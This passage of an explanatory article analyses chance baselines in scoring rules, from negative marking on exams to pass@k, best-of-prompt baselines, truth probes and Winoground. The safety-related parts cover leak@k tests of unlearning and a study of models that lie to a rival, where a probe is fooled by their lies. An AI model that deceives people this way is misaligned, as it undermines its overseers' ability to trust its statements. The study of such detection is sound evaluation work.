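Educators call this *formula scoring* or *negative marking*, though the second name also covers other penalties. Under the know-or-guess model, every wrong answer is a failed guess, and n − 1 wrong answers come with one lucky guess on average, so about W/(n − 1) right answers were lucky guesses. A student with 40 right and 60 wrong answers on 100 four-option items scores 40 − 60/3 = 20. This matches the chance-corrected score of 0.2, as it always does when the student answers every item. *Disentangling Visual and Factual Correctness in LVLMs' Visualization Literacy* (2026) borrows this kind of correction from education to score models that read charts.

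If everyone answers every item, formula scoring cannot change the ranking, because it only stretches and shifts the scale. *Effects of Test Length and Scoring Methods on Pass or Fail Classification* (Pink, Meisel and colleagues, 2026) simulated medical exams with five-option items, where each student followed the know-or-guess model and needed to know half the answers to deserve a pass. The matching pass mark was 60% for counting right answers, 50% for formula scoring and 20% for right minus wrong. With those marks, the three rules passed the same students. With a pass mark of 60% under every rule, students would have needed to know 50%, 60% and 75% of the answers respectively.

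The penalty can make a real difference only if students respond by leaving items blank. *The effect of the attitude towards risk/ambiguity on examination grades*, a study at a Portuguese medical school, describes encouraging blanks as the second purpose of formula scoring, after removing the noise from random answers. Future doctors should learn to recognize what they don't know, but students answer nearly everything when wrong answers aren't penalized.

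However, the formula still rewards guessing by students with partial knowledge. A student who has narrowed four options down to two gains 1/2 × 1 − 1/2 × 1/3, or 1/3 of a point on average, by guessing. An equally knowledgeable but cautious student who leaves the item blank gets nothing, so the mark partly measures willingness to take risks. The formula also treats every wrong answer as a guess, although some come from firm misconceptions. A student who knows 20% of the answers, is sure of a wrong answer on another 20% and guesses on the rest will get 35% right on average. The formula reduces this to 13%, well below the 20% the student knows.

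Kanzow and colleagues found 21 rules for scoring single-choice items in 258 sources. Depending on the rule, a guesser averages between −2.2 and +0.84 points on a five-option item. They recommend the simplest rule, 1 point for a right answer and 0 otherwise, with a pass mark that accounts for the chance rate. They also point out that some countries, including Germany, may not legally accept penalties for wrong answers.

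Elimination tests are designed to keep the penalty for wrong answers while giving credit for partial knowledge. Bond, Bodger and colleagues (2013) report in *Negatively-Marked MCQ Assessments That Reward Partial Knowledge Do Not Introduce Gender Bias* that such tests improved students' performance and satisfaction and reduced their anxiety. *Elimination testing with adapted scoring reduces guessing and anxiety in multiple-choice assessments* also found less anxiety, but found that average grades were no higher than with negative marking.

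### Stating the penalty to a language model

Language models face the same incentive as students. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out that when a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0, admitting ignorance can never be the best policy. Of the ten popular benchmarks it examines, nine give no credit for abstaining. It proposes that each question state a threshold t and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, so that answering pays only if the model's probability of being right exceeds t. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 and 9 points at 0.9. (The text of the paper gives 2 points for 0.75, which does not fit its formula.)

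Formula scoring is a special case of this scheme. Its penalty of 1/(n − 1) corresponds to a threshold of 1/n, the chance rate for one guess. This removes the reward for blind guessing but still rewards any guess that is even slightly better than blind. To deter a responder who has narrowed the answer to two equally likely options, the penalty must be more than 1 point.

Models do not necessarily act on a stated penalty. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on short-answer questions. At a threshold of 0.75, all 12 scored worse than if they had abstained every time. Adding a line that told the models to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have made the models more cautious, but the abstention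 rate fell by 0.8 percentage points. The models responded to the prompt's wording but hardly at all to the threshold. Larger models may do better, but a tester can't assume that a model's score under negative marking reflects a sensible choice about when to answer.

### Six alternative schemes on 31 models

Balepur and colleagues suggested in 2025 that AI evaluators adopt penalties, elimination and confidence ratings from education. They added that stress, the main drawback for people, is not a concern when testing language models. *Check The Scoreboard* tests the idea by comparing ordinary scoring with six alternatives on 1,000 questions each from ARC (school science), MMLU (57 college subjects) and SuperGPQA (285 graduate subjects). The alternatives are negative marking, elimination, elimination with penalties, answer-until-correct and two schemes based on confidence.

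In one of the confidence schemes, the model chooses low, medium or high confidence for its answer. At low confidence, it gains 1 point if right and loses nothing if wrong. At medium confidence, it gains or loses 2 points, and at high confidence, it gains 3 or loses 6. Medium confidence has a higher expected score than low when the probability of being right is above 2/3, and high has a higher expected score than medium when it is above 4/5. In the other scheme, the model distributes probability across all the options.

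To tell a real change in ranking from noise, the researchers also reworded the ordinary instructions. On ARC, the ranking under the new wording had a correlation of 0.93 with the original, where 1 means an identical order. Negative marking (0.94) and betting (0.95) changed the order no more than rewording did. The correlation was 0.86 for both answer-until-correct and spreading probability, and 0.80 for the two elimination schemes. ARC is an easy test on which 23 of the 31 models scored above 95%, so small differences can move a model many places. The shifts on SuperGPQA are harder to dismiss as noise. GPT-4.1 went from 17th under ordinary scoring to 4th under answer-until-correct, and GPT-5.2 went from 18th to 3rd.

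Some score changes probably reflect trouble with the response format rather than knowledge. Llama 3.1 70B answered 88.5% of the ARC questions correctly under ordinary scoring, but scored 0 when asked to spread its probability across the options. Under elimination it scored 0.14, less than a guesser would get by eliminating one option at random.

One model's results under negative marking illustrate the objection about risk-taking. If GPT-5 had answered every MMLU question, the penalties would have reduced its ordinary score of 93.8% to 0.917, and it actually scored 0.920. Command R+, which abstained more than any other model, would have gone from 75.1% to 0.668 if it had answered every question, but it scored only 0.618. Abstaining on items where it could only guess would not have lowered its score on average, so it seems to have skipped many that it had a better-than-chance probability of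 getting right.

The guesser's average of 0.5 under answer-until-correct holds for any number of options, not just four. The score is (r − 1)/(n − 1), where n is the number of options and r is the number still available when the responder picks the right one. For a guesser, every value of r from n down to 1 is equally likely, so r averages (n + 1)/2. The average score is therefore

((n + 1)/2 − 1)/(n − 1) = 1/2.

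This assumes that the responder may try all the options. With ten options and only three tries, a guesser would average 0.27.

SuperGPQA questions have about ten options, so under the know-or-guess model, GPT-4.1's ordinary score of 39.4% corresponds to p = 0.33 and predicts a score of at most 0.66 under answer-until-correct. GPT-4.1 scored 0.805, which suggests that its second and third choices were much better than guesses. Weaker models' scores are harder to interpret. Command R7B scored 0.166, far below 0.5, perhaps because the scheme allowed fewer tries than there were options, or because the model wasted some tries. Claude 3.7 Sonnet dropped from 0.364 to 0.291, although first-try successes alone should have earned it about 0.364.

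The main attraction of answer-until-correct scoring is its agreement with user preferences. It often predicted the ranking on LLM Arena, where people vote between pairs of responses, better than any other scheme did, especially for technical requests. In a comparison on ARC with a subset of the models, the correlation with the Arena ranking was 0.79 for ordinary scoring, 0.86 for answer-until-correct, and 0.89 when models reviewed their first answer once without being told whether it was right. The researchers conclude that users value the ability to self-correct. That is plausible, but the differences are small for so few models. Answer-until-correct also took about 29 times as much input text as ordinary scoring for a typical SuperGPQA question.

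*Check The Scoreboard* also gives each model an overall score, the plain average of its results across all schemes and benchmarks. This score can rank the models because all of them faced nearly the same mixture. But the schemes have different chance rates, so the score has no clear zero point, and readers cannot tell from it how far a model is above guessing.

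## Counting the best of several attempts, prompts or labelings

Answer-until-correct scoring gives a responder further tries but takes off points for each one. Testers of language models often allow further tries without a penalty. They run a model many times on each problem and count the problem as solved if any run succeeds, or they try many prompts and report the highest score. Both practices reward luck, but the first rewards it much more. On a test of 100 four-option items, a guesser who gets ten attempts at every item will get about 94 of them right at least once. If the same guesser takes the whole test ten times and reports only the best run, the expected score is about 32.

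### How pass@k works

If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds (pass@k) is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A test's pass@k is the average over its problems. The table shows pass@k on a four-option test when responders either know an answer or make a new guess on every attempt.

| Attempts (k) | Pure guesser | Knows 20% of the answers | Knows 60% of the answers |
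|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 40% | 70% |
| 2 | 43.75% | 55% | 77.5% |
| 4 | 68.4% | 74.7% | 87.3% |
| 8 | 90.0% | 92.0% | 96.0% |
| 16 | 99.0% | 99.2% | 99.6% |

With one attempt, the best-informed responder is 45 points ahead of the guesser. With 16 attempts, the lead is 0.6 points.

A tester doesn't know p and has to estimate pass@k from a limited number of runs. The usual method is to collect n responses to a problem, with n at least as large as k, and count the c correct ones. The estimate is then

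1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

*LUMOS* (2026) describes this as drawing k of the n responses without replacement. The formula is the same as the one for distinct guesses, with responses in place of options and correct responses in place of accepted answers. If one of ten responses is correct, half of the possible sets of five contain it, so the estimate of pass@5 is 50%. Putting the observed success rate of 0.1 into 1 − (1 − p)^k instead gives 41%, and this method underestimates pass@k on average. The formula with combinations is unbiased because any k of the n independent responses are a fair sample of k attempts, and the formula averages over all such samples.

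### What happens at large k

As long as p is above zero, pass@k approaches 1 as k grows. This matters for a dispute about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answers and rewards the correct ones. Models trained this way usually beat the base models they started from at k = 1, but the base models often overtake them when k is large. Some researchers have concluded that the training shrinks the range of problems a model can solve.

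In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) object that luck could produce the same crossover. One of their examples is a set of probability problems from OMEGA, a collection of computer-generated mathematics problems. The problems have no listed options, but the test set has only 30 different answers. With 8,192 attempts per problem, the base model solved every problem. Guessing at random from the 30 answers would solve 98.7% of them with 128 attempts per problem.

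This doesn't prove that the base model was guessing. A model that found a sound solution once in a thousand attempts would also solve over 99.9% of the problems in 8,192 attempts. With that many attempts, a tester can't use pass@k to distinguish rare competence from luck, and would have to read the successful solutions or compare the whole curve with a guesser's.

Some researchers now leave multiple-choice questions out of pass@k. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *INFUSER*, excluded purely multiple-choice tasks because guessing inflates the result. Xiao, Koo and colleagues (2025), in *ProxyThinker*, removed the multiple-choice items from a set of visual mathematics problems, leaving 114. On those problems, a model trained with reinforcement learning scored higher than its base model up to k = 4 and lower after that. Guessing among listed options cannot explain this reversal, but lucky guesses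 at short numerical answers might.

### Requiring a minimum success rate

Dragoi and colleagues propose Cover@τ, the share of problems that a model solves in at least a fraction τ of its attempts. Suppose model A has a 50% chance on every problem, while model B always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but A's pass@4 is 94% and B's is still 50%. Cover@τ gives A 100% for τ up to 0.5 and 0% above that, while B gets 50% at every threshold. Which model is preferable depends on whether the user needs some chance of success on every problem or reliable success on some of them.

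The two measures are closely related. For a single problem with success rate p,

1 − (1 − p)^k = ∫₀ᵖ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) dτ.

The problem therefore contributes at every threshold from 0 up to p. Averaged over all problems, the share that still contributes at threshold τ is exactly Cover@τ, which gives

pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) Cover@τ dτ.

So pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds. The weights, k(1 − τ)^(k−1), are the density of a Beta(1, k) distribution. At k = 1 every threshold has equal weight, and pass@1 is the area under the Cover@τ curve. As k grows, the weight moves towards thresholds near zero. At k = 16, 99.0% of the weight is on thresholds below 0.25. A four-option guesser has a Cover@τ of 100% up to 0.25 and 0% beyond, so its pass@16 is also 99.0%, as the table shows.

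The threshold can change which training method looks best. On a set of integration problems, a model trained with the common algorithm GRPO was compared with one trained with KL-Cov, a variant meant to keep a model's answers varied. The GRPO model led by 59.7% to 58.6% on pass@1 and by 66.0% to 62.0% at a threshold of 0.2, but the KL-Cov model led by 56.3% to 48.7% at a threshold of 0.8. On OMEGA problems that differed from the training problems, the base model solved 14.9% at a threshold of 0.2 and only 1.1% at 0.8, so nearly all of its successes were unreliable.

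Cover@τ screens out guessing only if the threshold is above the chance rate. The lower threshold of 0.2 is reasonable for numerical answers, but it would let a guesser pass every four-option item. The number of runs also matters, because with ten runs per item and a threshold of 0.5, a four-option guesser would still pass about 8% of the items.

### Turning several runs into one score

Testers who repeat each question can combine the runs in other ways, each with its own chance rate. The table compares five of these methods on four-option items with five runs each. The last column is for a model that has a 60% chance of answering each item correctly on each run and spreads its errors evenly over the other three options.

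| A question's score | Guesser who guesses afresh | Guesser who repeats one guess | Model right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the five runs | 25% | 25% | 60% |
| Right in at least one run | 76.3% | 25% | 99.0% |
| Right in at least three runs | 10.4% | 25% | 68.3% |
| Right in all five runs | 0.1% | 25% | 7.8% |
| Most common answer is right (ties broken at random) | 25% | 25% | 81% |

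Averaging the scores and taking the most common answer are the only methods that keep the chance rate at 25% for both kinds of guesser. Taking the most common answer favours no option if the guesses are random, and it detects knowledge that appears in only some runs.

"Majority" can mean requiring more than half of the responses to be right, or it can mean scoring only the most common answer. Dragoi and colleagues point out that the first is the same as Cover@τ with a threshold of 0.5. The second has no fixed threshold, because a right answer that appears in only two of five runs can still be the most common if the three wrong answers all differ.

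Gabay and colleagues counted a university exam question as solved if a model answered it correctly in at least three of five runs. The chance rate for one run was 28%. Under the three-of-five rule, a guesser would score about 14% by making a new guess each time, or 28% by always repeating the same guess. The right baseline for a real model is between the two, and readers can estimate it only if the tester publishes the individual answers.

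### Cheap guessers in cost comparisons

Price comparisons can also account for repeated attempts. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) divides the cost of one attempt by the probability that it succeeds, which gives the expected cost of one correct answer. A model that costs 2 cents per attempt and is right half the time has a cost-of-pass of 4 cents. For each question, the paper then uses the cost of the model or of a human expert, whichever is lower, so the expert's fee applies wherever the model never succeeds.

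They noticed that a random guesser does very well on this measure. When they told a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, to output random options, its cost per correct answer was about $0.0002 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The best real model on the list, OpenAI's o1, cost $8.07. On BBQ, a test of social bias, the guesser cost $0.00008 and the best real model $0.0062. The gap is much larger on GPQA-Diamond, probably because most of the $8.07 is expert fees for questions that o1 never got right. The guesser avoids those fees because it has some chance of getting each question right.

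The calculation leaves out the cost of recognizing the right answer. If checking an answer costs $1, a nearly free random guesser on four-option questions costs about $4 per correct answer, because it needs four attempts on average and someone must check each one. A model that charges 2 cents per attempt and is right 80% of the time costs about $1.28 per correct answer. Erol and colleagues suggest fixes such as charging for failed attempts, requiring several successes in a row, or shuffling the options and requiring the same answer each time.

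### When one success is enough for harm

For some safety questions, counting any success is the right approach. If an attacker can query a model a hundred times and needs only one working answer, the average quality of the responses is a poor measure of the danger. *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) applies this reasoning to unlearning. Most tests of unlearning use *greedy decoding*, in which the model always outputs its most probable next piece of text. A model can pass such a test while still giving the supposedly forgotten answer a substantial probability, so the answer can still appear in ordinary use, where outputs are sampled according to their probabilities.

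Their measure, leak@k, is the expected score of the most revealing of k responses. When each response scores 0 or 1, this is pass@k for information the model should no longer have. They sampled 200 responses per question and estimated leak@k with the formula for pass@k, extended to graded scores. The table shows some of their results on TOFU, a set of questions about fictional authors. A response scores 1 if an automatic judge finds that it implies the reference answer.

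| Model | k = 1 | k = 8 | k = 32 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.791 | 0.886 |
| After unlearning with NPO | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.629 | 0.745 |
| After unlearning with BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.307 | 0.437 | 0.552 |
| After unlearning with RULE-GradDiff | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.019 | 0.041 |
| Trained without the data to be forgotten | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.508 | 0.622 |

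The last row matters most for interpreting the others, because that model never saw the answers, yet it "leaked" 62% of them in 128 attempts. Some of the answers must be easy to guess, and the automatic judge may also have accepted some wrong ones. A question from a different test, built on news articles, shows how a model might guess correctly. It asks which bus route will replace route 666 to Hel in Poland. A model trained without the article gave the correct answer, 669, in one of 64 samples. It may have learned the number elsewhere, but a three-digit number close to 666 is also an obvious guess.

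The 0.622 is therefore a guessing floor. NPO scores 0.745, above that floor, which is evidence that it left some of the knowledge in place. BLUR-NPO's rise from 0.109 to 0.552 is no evidence of a leak, because it ends below the floor. Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that almost all existing methods fail to achieve real forgetting, but this comparison doesn't support so strong a claim. Their own method, RULE-GradDiff, scores near zero. A model that lacked the knowledge should score about as well as the one trained without it, so RULE-GradDiff has probably taught the model to avoid the right answers.

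Repeated sampling revealed partial knowledge that single answers missed. The original model's lead over the model trained without the data grew from 12 points at k = 1 to 28 points at k = 32, then shrank slightly. Under the know-or-guess model, the lead could only shrink as k increased. It grew because the original model often gave the right answer a moderate probability without making it the most likely one.

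On the four-option biology questions in WMDP, Reisizadeh and colleagues report that a model unlearned with RMU, the method published together with WMDP, leaked more as the number of samples k rose. But any model whose answers vary will do that, and a pure guesser would reach 99% at k = 16. Their test without options is better evidence, and there too the RMU model revealed more with more samples when the sampling was highly random. The NPO model stayed at 26% for every k on the multiple-choice version, so it must have given practically the same answers on every run. Its flat curve therefore reflects a lack of variety and not just a lack of knowledge. When the researchers added a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", the NPO model chose it more than 90% of the time.

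The argument for counting any success also depends on the attacker being able to tell which response succeeded. That is realistic for a computer exploit, which the attacker can run to see whether it works, but much less realistic for a question of fact. Someone who asks a guesser the same four-option question 16 times will almost certainly see the right answer, but will see each of the three wrong ones about as often, and so will learn nothing.

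*Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (2026) measures how much of the gain from extra attempts remains when someone has to choose among the answers. In its main experiment, pass@k rose from 73.6% to 96.0%. Without an answer key, choosing the answer to which the model gave the highest probability reached only 76.7%, and majority voting reached 78.7%. A safety tester can report both pass@k, for attackers who can check the answers, and the accuracy of the best available selection method, for those who can't.

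### How grader errors accumulate

Any-success scoring is also vulnerable to grader mistakes. If a grader accepts a wrong answer with probability f, and its errors are independent, a model that never answers correctly will pass at least once in k attempts with probability 1 − (1 − f)^k. With a false-positive rate of 1%, this is 9.6% for ten attempts and 63% for 100. If a model made 100 attempts at each of 100 problems it could not solve, about 63 of the problems would appear solved. Keeping the chance of a false success below 5% over 100 attempts would require a false-positive rate of about 0.05%.

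Wrongly rejected answers mostly stop affecting the score when k is large. If a grader rejects one correct answer in ten, a model that is often right will soon produce another that passes. A large k therefore hides a grader's excessive strictness and magnifies its leniency. Wrongly accepted answers accumulate more slowly if the model keeps giving the same wrong answer and the grader always judges it the same way, but then a single misjudged answer can count as a success on every run.

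The dangerous errors, wrong responses graded as correct, are easy to find because a tester needs to read only the responses that passed. For a problem with one success in 100 attempts, that means reading one response. If the success is a grading error, the tester can remove it before calculating pass@k.

The chance of passing a task by guessing grows with the number of attempts in the same way. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) includes a checklist for auditors that treats guessing as a minimal concern if it would succeed less than about 10% of the time. This threshold is sensible for one attempt. But a task that a guesser passes 5% of the time would get the minimal rating, and with 16 attempts the guesser would have a 56% chance of passing it at least once.

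### The best of several prompts

A tester can also pick the best of several scores on the whole test. Language models are sensitive to the wording of a prompt and to the worked examples in it, so researchers often try many prompts on the same questions and report the highest score. This inflates the score much less than pass@k does, because luck on individual questions averages out over the test. But it can still make a model that is no better than random guessing appear to beat chance.

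Yauney and Mimno proposed in 2024 that testers compare the best of t prompts with the best of t random guessers. Let F(x) be the probability that one guesser gets at most x of n items right. All t guessers get at most x right with probability F(x)^t, so the best of them gets exactly x right with probability F(x)^t − F(x − 1)^t. Multiplying each possible score by its probability and adding up gives the expected best score:

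(1/n) × Σ x [F(x)^t − F(x − 1)^t], with x running from 0 to n.

For 100 four-option items and ten guessers, this *maximum random baseline* is about 32%, compared with the chance rate of 25%. With 200 guessers it is about 37%. With ten guessers and 1,000 items it is about 27%, because random scores vary less on longer tests. A single guesser scores at least 33% on the 100-item test about 4.5% of the time, so many researchers would call that score significant, but the best of ten guessers reaches it about 37% of the time.

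Yauney and Mimno tested six language models with about 7 billion parameters on 16 tasks from BIG-bench Lite, a collection meant to be difficult for the models of the time. They tried up to 200 sets of worked examples per task and kept the best. Of 288 results, 255 were above the ordinary chance rate, but 56 of those, or 22%, did not beat the maximum random baseline. Four tasks accounted for 44 of the 56. In one of the four, models had to identify a film from a string of emoji. It had only 100 items, few enough that a prompt could score noticeably above chance by luck.

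The problem was smaller in other researchers' published results. When Yauney and Mimno reanalysed experiments that had tried ten wordings of the instructions, 3.3% of the above-chance results on one set of tasks and 6.0% on another failed to beat the stricter baseline. Models that score far above chance beat either baseline, so the stricter one matters most for weak models, hard tasks and tests with few questions. Those conditions still arise in safety work, for example when a tester tries many prompts to find out whether a model has kept any of the knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove.

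The maximum random baseline is too strict when prompts are similar. If two prompts differ by a single word, the model may answer nearly every item in the same way, so 200 such prompts offer far fewer than 200 separate chances of a lucky score. A tester can avoid this problem by choosing the prompt on one set of items and scoring it once on another, where the ordinary chance rate applies. Using the stricter baseline also requires knowing the number of prompts, which Yauney and Mimno found that researchers seldom report. In a sample of 20 conference papers from 2023, six used several prompts, three of those stated that they reported the best result, and only one gave the number of tries. Picking the best of several outcome measures after an experiment, as some telepathy researchers did, inflates results in the same way.

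### Truth probes and the better of two labelings

Even a choice between two ways of labeling the same answers raises the chance rate. This choice arises with *probes*, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. Safety researchers want a probe that detects whether a model represents a statement as true, because it might reveal when the model's output contradicts that representation. Training such a probe usually requires statements that people have labeled true or false, but human labels may be wrong or unavailable for the questions that matter.

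*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), a method that needs no labels. It turns each question into a pair of statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records the model's internal activity on both. A probe then maps this activity to a number between 0 and 1 for each statement. Training pushes the two numbers to add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should, and pushes them away from the uninformative solution where both are 0.5.

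This sorts the answers into two groups but doesn't identify which group is true, because swapping "true" and "false" everywhere satisfies the training goal equally well. Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, chose whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy on the test items. They did this for simplicity and note that the original paper describes a way to choose without labels.

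A probe scored under the better of two opposite labelings can never score below 50%. On 100 balanced items, a guesser typically gets about four more or four fewer than 50 right, and flipping the labels when the score is below 50% turns four fewer into four more. The expected score from guessing is therefore about 54%. It is about 59% on 20 items and about 51% on 1,000. Taking the better of two independent guessers on 100 items would give slightly less, about 53%, because both can score below 50% at once, which is impossible for a labeling and its opposite.

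A random probe does much better than these figures suggest. Fry and colleagues averaged results over four sets of model activations and five datasets. Probes pointing in random directions reached 63.9%, CCS 71.1%, and probes trained with labels 86.7%. On one of the models, GPT-Neo, random probes scored 56.0% and CCS 55.1%. Random probes seem to do this well because the two halves of each pair differ in little except the answer. Truth can therefore be one of the most prominent differences between them, and even a random direction will capture some of it. The right floor for CCS here is 63.9%, not 54%, and CCS closed about a third of the gap between that floor and the probes trained with labels.

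Flipping the labels can also hide a serious failure. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) studied models that told the truth to an ally and lied to a rival. The researchers trained probes only on conversations with the ally, where the true answer was always the one the model was supposed to give. They scored the probes by *AUROC*, the probability that a probe ranks a random true item above a random false one, so 0.5 is chance. One of these probes scored 0.006 on conversations with the rival. It had learned to detect the answer the model was going to give, so it almost always ranked lies above truths. Under better-of-two scoring, its score would have been 0.994, and it would have looked like an excellent truth detector. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000, so the information about truth was present even when the models lied.

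Even a high score with the labels the right way round may not reflect truth. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) showed that CCS can pick up an irrelevant feature that differs between the two halves of a pair. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) examined when this happens. They trained CCS probes on nine datasets, with 30 random starting points each, using the activity of Llama-2-7B. On simple factual statements about cities, accuracy was 99% from every start. On COPA, a test of everyday cause and effect, it averaged 59% or 48%, depending on which word's activity the probe read. On RTE, a test of whether one text implies another, it averaged 54%. If the tester had picked the better labeling on the test items, no average could have fallen below 50%, so these scores are not inflated in that way.

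Schouten and Bloem then replaced the training procedure with a direct calculation that ranks all directions by how consistently they separate the two halves of the pairs. On most of the datasets where CCS worked well, one direction stood out. On COPA, two did, and the stronger one tracked whether an answer described something pleasant or unpleasant. For a guest at dinner, "went hungry" was at one end and "were gracious" at the other. The second direction predicted the true answer with 70% accuracy, compared with 68% for the best CCS probe. Both figures are somewhat inflated, because the 68% is the best result from 30 starting points and the researchers turned to the second direction only after the first had failed.

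A tester can remove the inflation from flipping by using a few labeled items to decide which group means "true" and then scoring the probe on other items. The chance rate then returns to 50%, and a probe that mixes up true and false on most of the new items scores below that.

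## Scoring paired and grouped items together

Flipping a probe's labels or allowing extra attempts makes a lucky score more likely. Some testers instead make lucky scores less likely by grouping near-identical items and giving credit only if the model gets all of them right. This all-match rule also penalizes a model that relies on something the items have in common.

### Winograd twins

The practice grew out of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common sense from 2012. One item gives the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it is too large" and asks whether "it" means the trophy or the suitcase. A second version ends in "small", which changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. A model that always picks the trophy gets one of the two right, so it scores 50% without understanding either sentence.

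The Winograd Schema Challenge originally scored each sentence separately. *Back to Square One* (Elazar, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) proposed giving each group the lowest score of any item in it, so that a pair of twin sentences counts only if both answers are right. Someone who tosses a coin for each sentence gets 50% of the sentences right on average, but only 25% of the pairs. A model that gives the same answer to both twins never passes, because their correct answers differ.

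They applied this rule to RoBERTa-large, a 2019 language model that they had trained on similar questions. On WinoGrande, a larger collection of such sentences, the model got 71.5% of the sentences right but only 58.5% of the pairs. The lower chance rate for pairs can account for all of this drop, because the chance-corrected score is 0.43 for sentences and 0.45 for pairs. On the original challenge, the scores were 89.7% for sentences and 79.4% for pairs, or 0.79 and 0.73 after correction, so the stricter rule removed a little more than lucky guesses.

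To test whether the wording gave answers away, Elazar and colleagues cut the sentences down to fragments such as "because it is too large", which don't contain enough information to answer. The model still chose correctly for 64.9% of the fragments from the original challenge, and it got both twins right in 33.9% of the pairs. Corrected for chance, these scores are 0.30 and 0.12, so scoring by pairs removed more than half of the unearned credit. Without the sentences that earlier researchers had found solvable by word association, the model still got 59.9% of the fragments right, but its score for pairs was exactly 25%, the chance level.

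Pairing fails when a shortcut works on both twins. In "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast", a model can pick the racecar just because it associates racecars with speed. If the twin ended in "slow", associating school buses with slowness would give the right answer too. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that their rule cannot detect a shortcut that solves every item in a group.

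### Groups of four or five

*NaturalBench* (2024) applies the idea to models that answer questions about images. Each group has two similar photographs and two questions, and each question has a different answer for each photograph. A model that ignores the photographs and gives the same answer for both gets each question right once and wrong once, so it never passes a group. Older tests were easier to beat without looking at the images. In one, the answer to "Does this artwork exist in the form of a painting?" was yes 97.5% of the time.

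A guesser who tosses a coin for each of the four answers passes one group in 16, or 6.25%. This baseline assumes that the guesser doesn't know how the group was built. The two yes-or-no questions were designed so that the answer to one is yes for the first photograph and no for the second, and the answers to the other are the reverse. A guesser who saw the whole group and knew this would have only two answer patterns to choose from, and would pass half the time.

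The same gap arises in tests of moral judgment. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, asked workers to write sets of four claims of the form "X deserves Y because of Z". The claims in each set differ by only a few words, and exactly two are reasonable. If a tester required all four judgments to be right, the chance rate would again be one in 16 for separate guesses, but one in six for a guesser who knew that exactly two claims were reasonable.

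Grouping makes scattered knowledge harder to detect. In one of its subtests, *Human Cognitive Benchmarks Reveal Foundational Visual Gaps in MLLMs* combines 400 yes-or-no items into 80 sets of five, which lowers the chance rate from 50% to about 3%. A model that knows 10% of the answers and guesses the rest has an expected lead over guessing of about five standard errors if the known answers fill complete sets. If they are scattered at random, it passes about 5% of the sets and leads by only one standard error. Scoring the 400 items separately gives a lead of two standard errors in both cases.

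### Winoground and its four similarity scores

Thrush, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Winoground*, adapted the twin format to images. Each of their 400 examples has two photographs and two captions that use the same words in a different order, such as "there is a mug in some grass" and "there is some grass in a mug". The models they tested do not answer questions. They take one photograph and one caption and output a number for how well the two match, so each example produces four similarity scores. Here is an invented example:

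| | Caption A: mug in grass | Caption B: grass in mug |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph A | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Photograph B | 0.35 | 0.30 |

An example can pass or fail three tests:

- The *text score* requires each photograph to have a higher similarity with its own caption than with the other one. The example above fails, because photograph B scores 0.35 with caption A and only 0.30 with its own.
- The *image score* requires each caption to have a higher similarity with its own photograph. The example passes, since 0.40 is higher than 0.35 and 0.30 is higher than 0.20.
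- The *group score* requires the example to pass both tests, so this one fails.

If the four numbers are random, the chance rate is 1/4 for both the text score and the image score, because each compares two separate pairs of numbers. The group score requires each correct pairing to beat both wrong pairings, so the two correct pairings must have the two highest numbers. There are six equally likely choices for which two numbers are highest, and only one is right, so the chance rate is 1/6, or 16.7%.

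Chance on Winoground's group score is higher than 1/16 because its four comparisons are not independent. Each number takes part in two comparisons, and a correct pairing that beats one wrong pairing probably has a high number, which makes it more likely to beat the other as well. Random numbers that pass the text score also pass the image score two times in three. In *NaturalBench*, the model gives four separate answers, so chance is 1/16, as with four coin tosses.

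No model that Thrush and colleagues tested in 2022 reached the group score expected by chance, 16.7%. The best scored 14.5%, and CLIP, a widely used model for comparing images with text, scored 8%. Crowd workers scored 85.5%.

### Scoring the best overall matching

Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Test-Time Matching*, argue that the group score systematically underestimates what models can do. They propose *group matching*, which compares whole assignments of captions to images. For a group of k images and k captions, it adds up the similarities of the k correct pairings and requires this total to be higher than the total for every other one-to-one assignment. With two images and two captions, writing s₁₂ for the similarity between image 1 and caption 2, the condition is

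s₁₁ + s₂₂ > s₁₂ + s₂₁.

The mug example fails the group score but passes this test, because the correct pairings total 0.40 + 0.30 = 0.70 and the incorrect ones total 0.20 + 0.35 = 0.55. Photograph B scores slightly higher with the wrong caption (0.35) than with its own (0.30), but that caption scores higher still with photograph A (0.40).

There are k! possible assignments, and random similarities make each equally likely to have the highest total, so the chance rate for group matching is 1/k!, as it would be for pairing up samples at random in a taste test. For the group score, Zhu and colleagues prove that the chance rate is

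(k − 1)!/(2k − 1)!.

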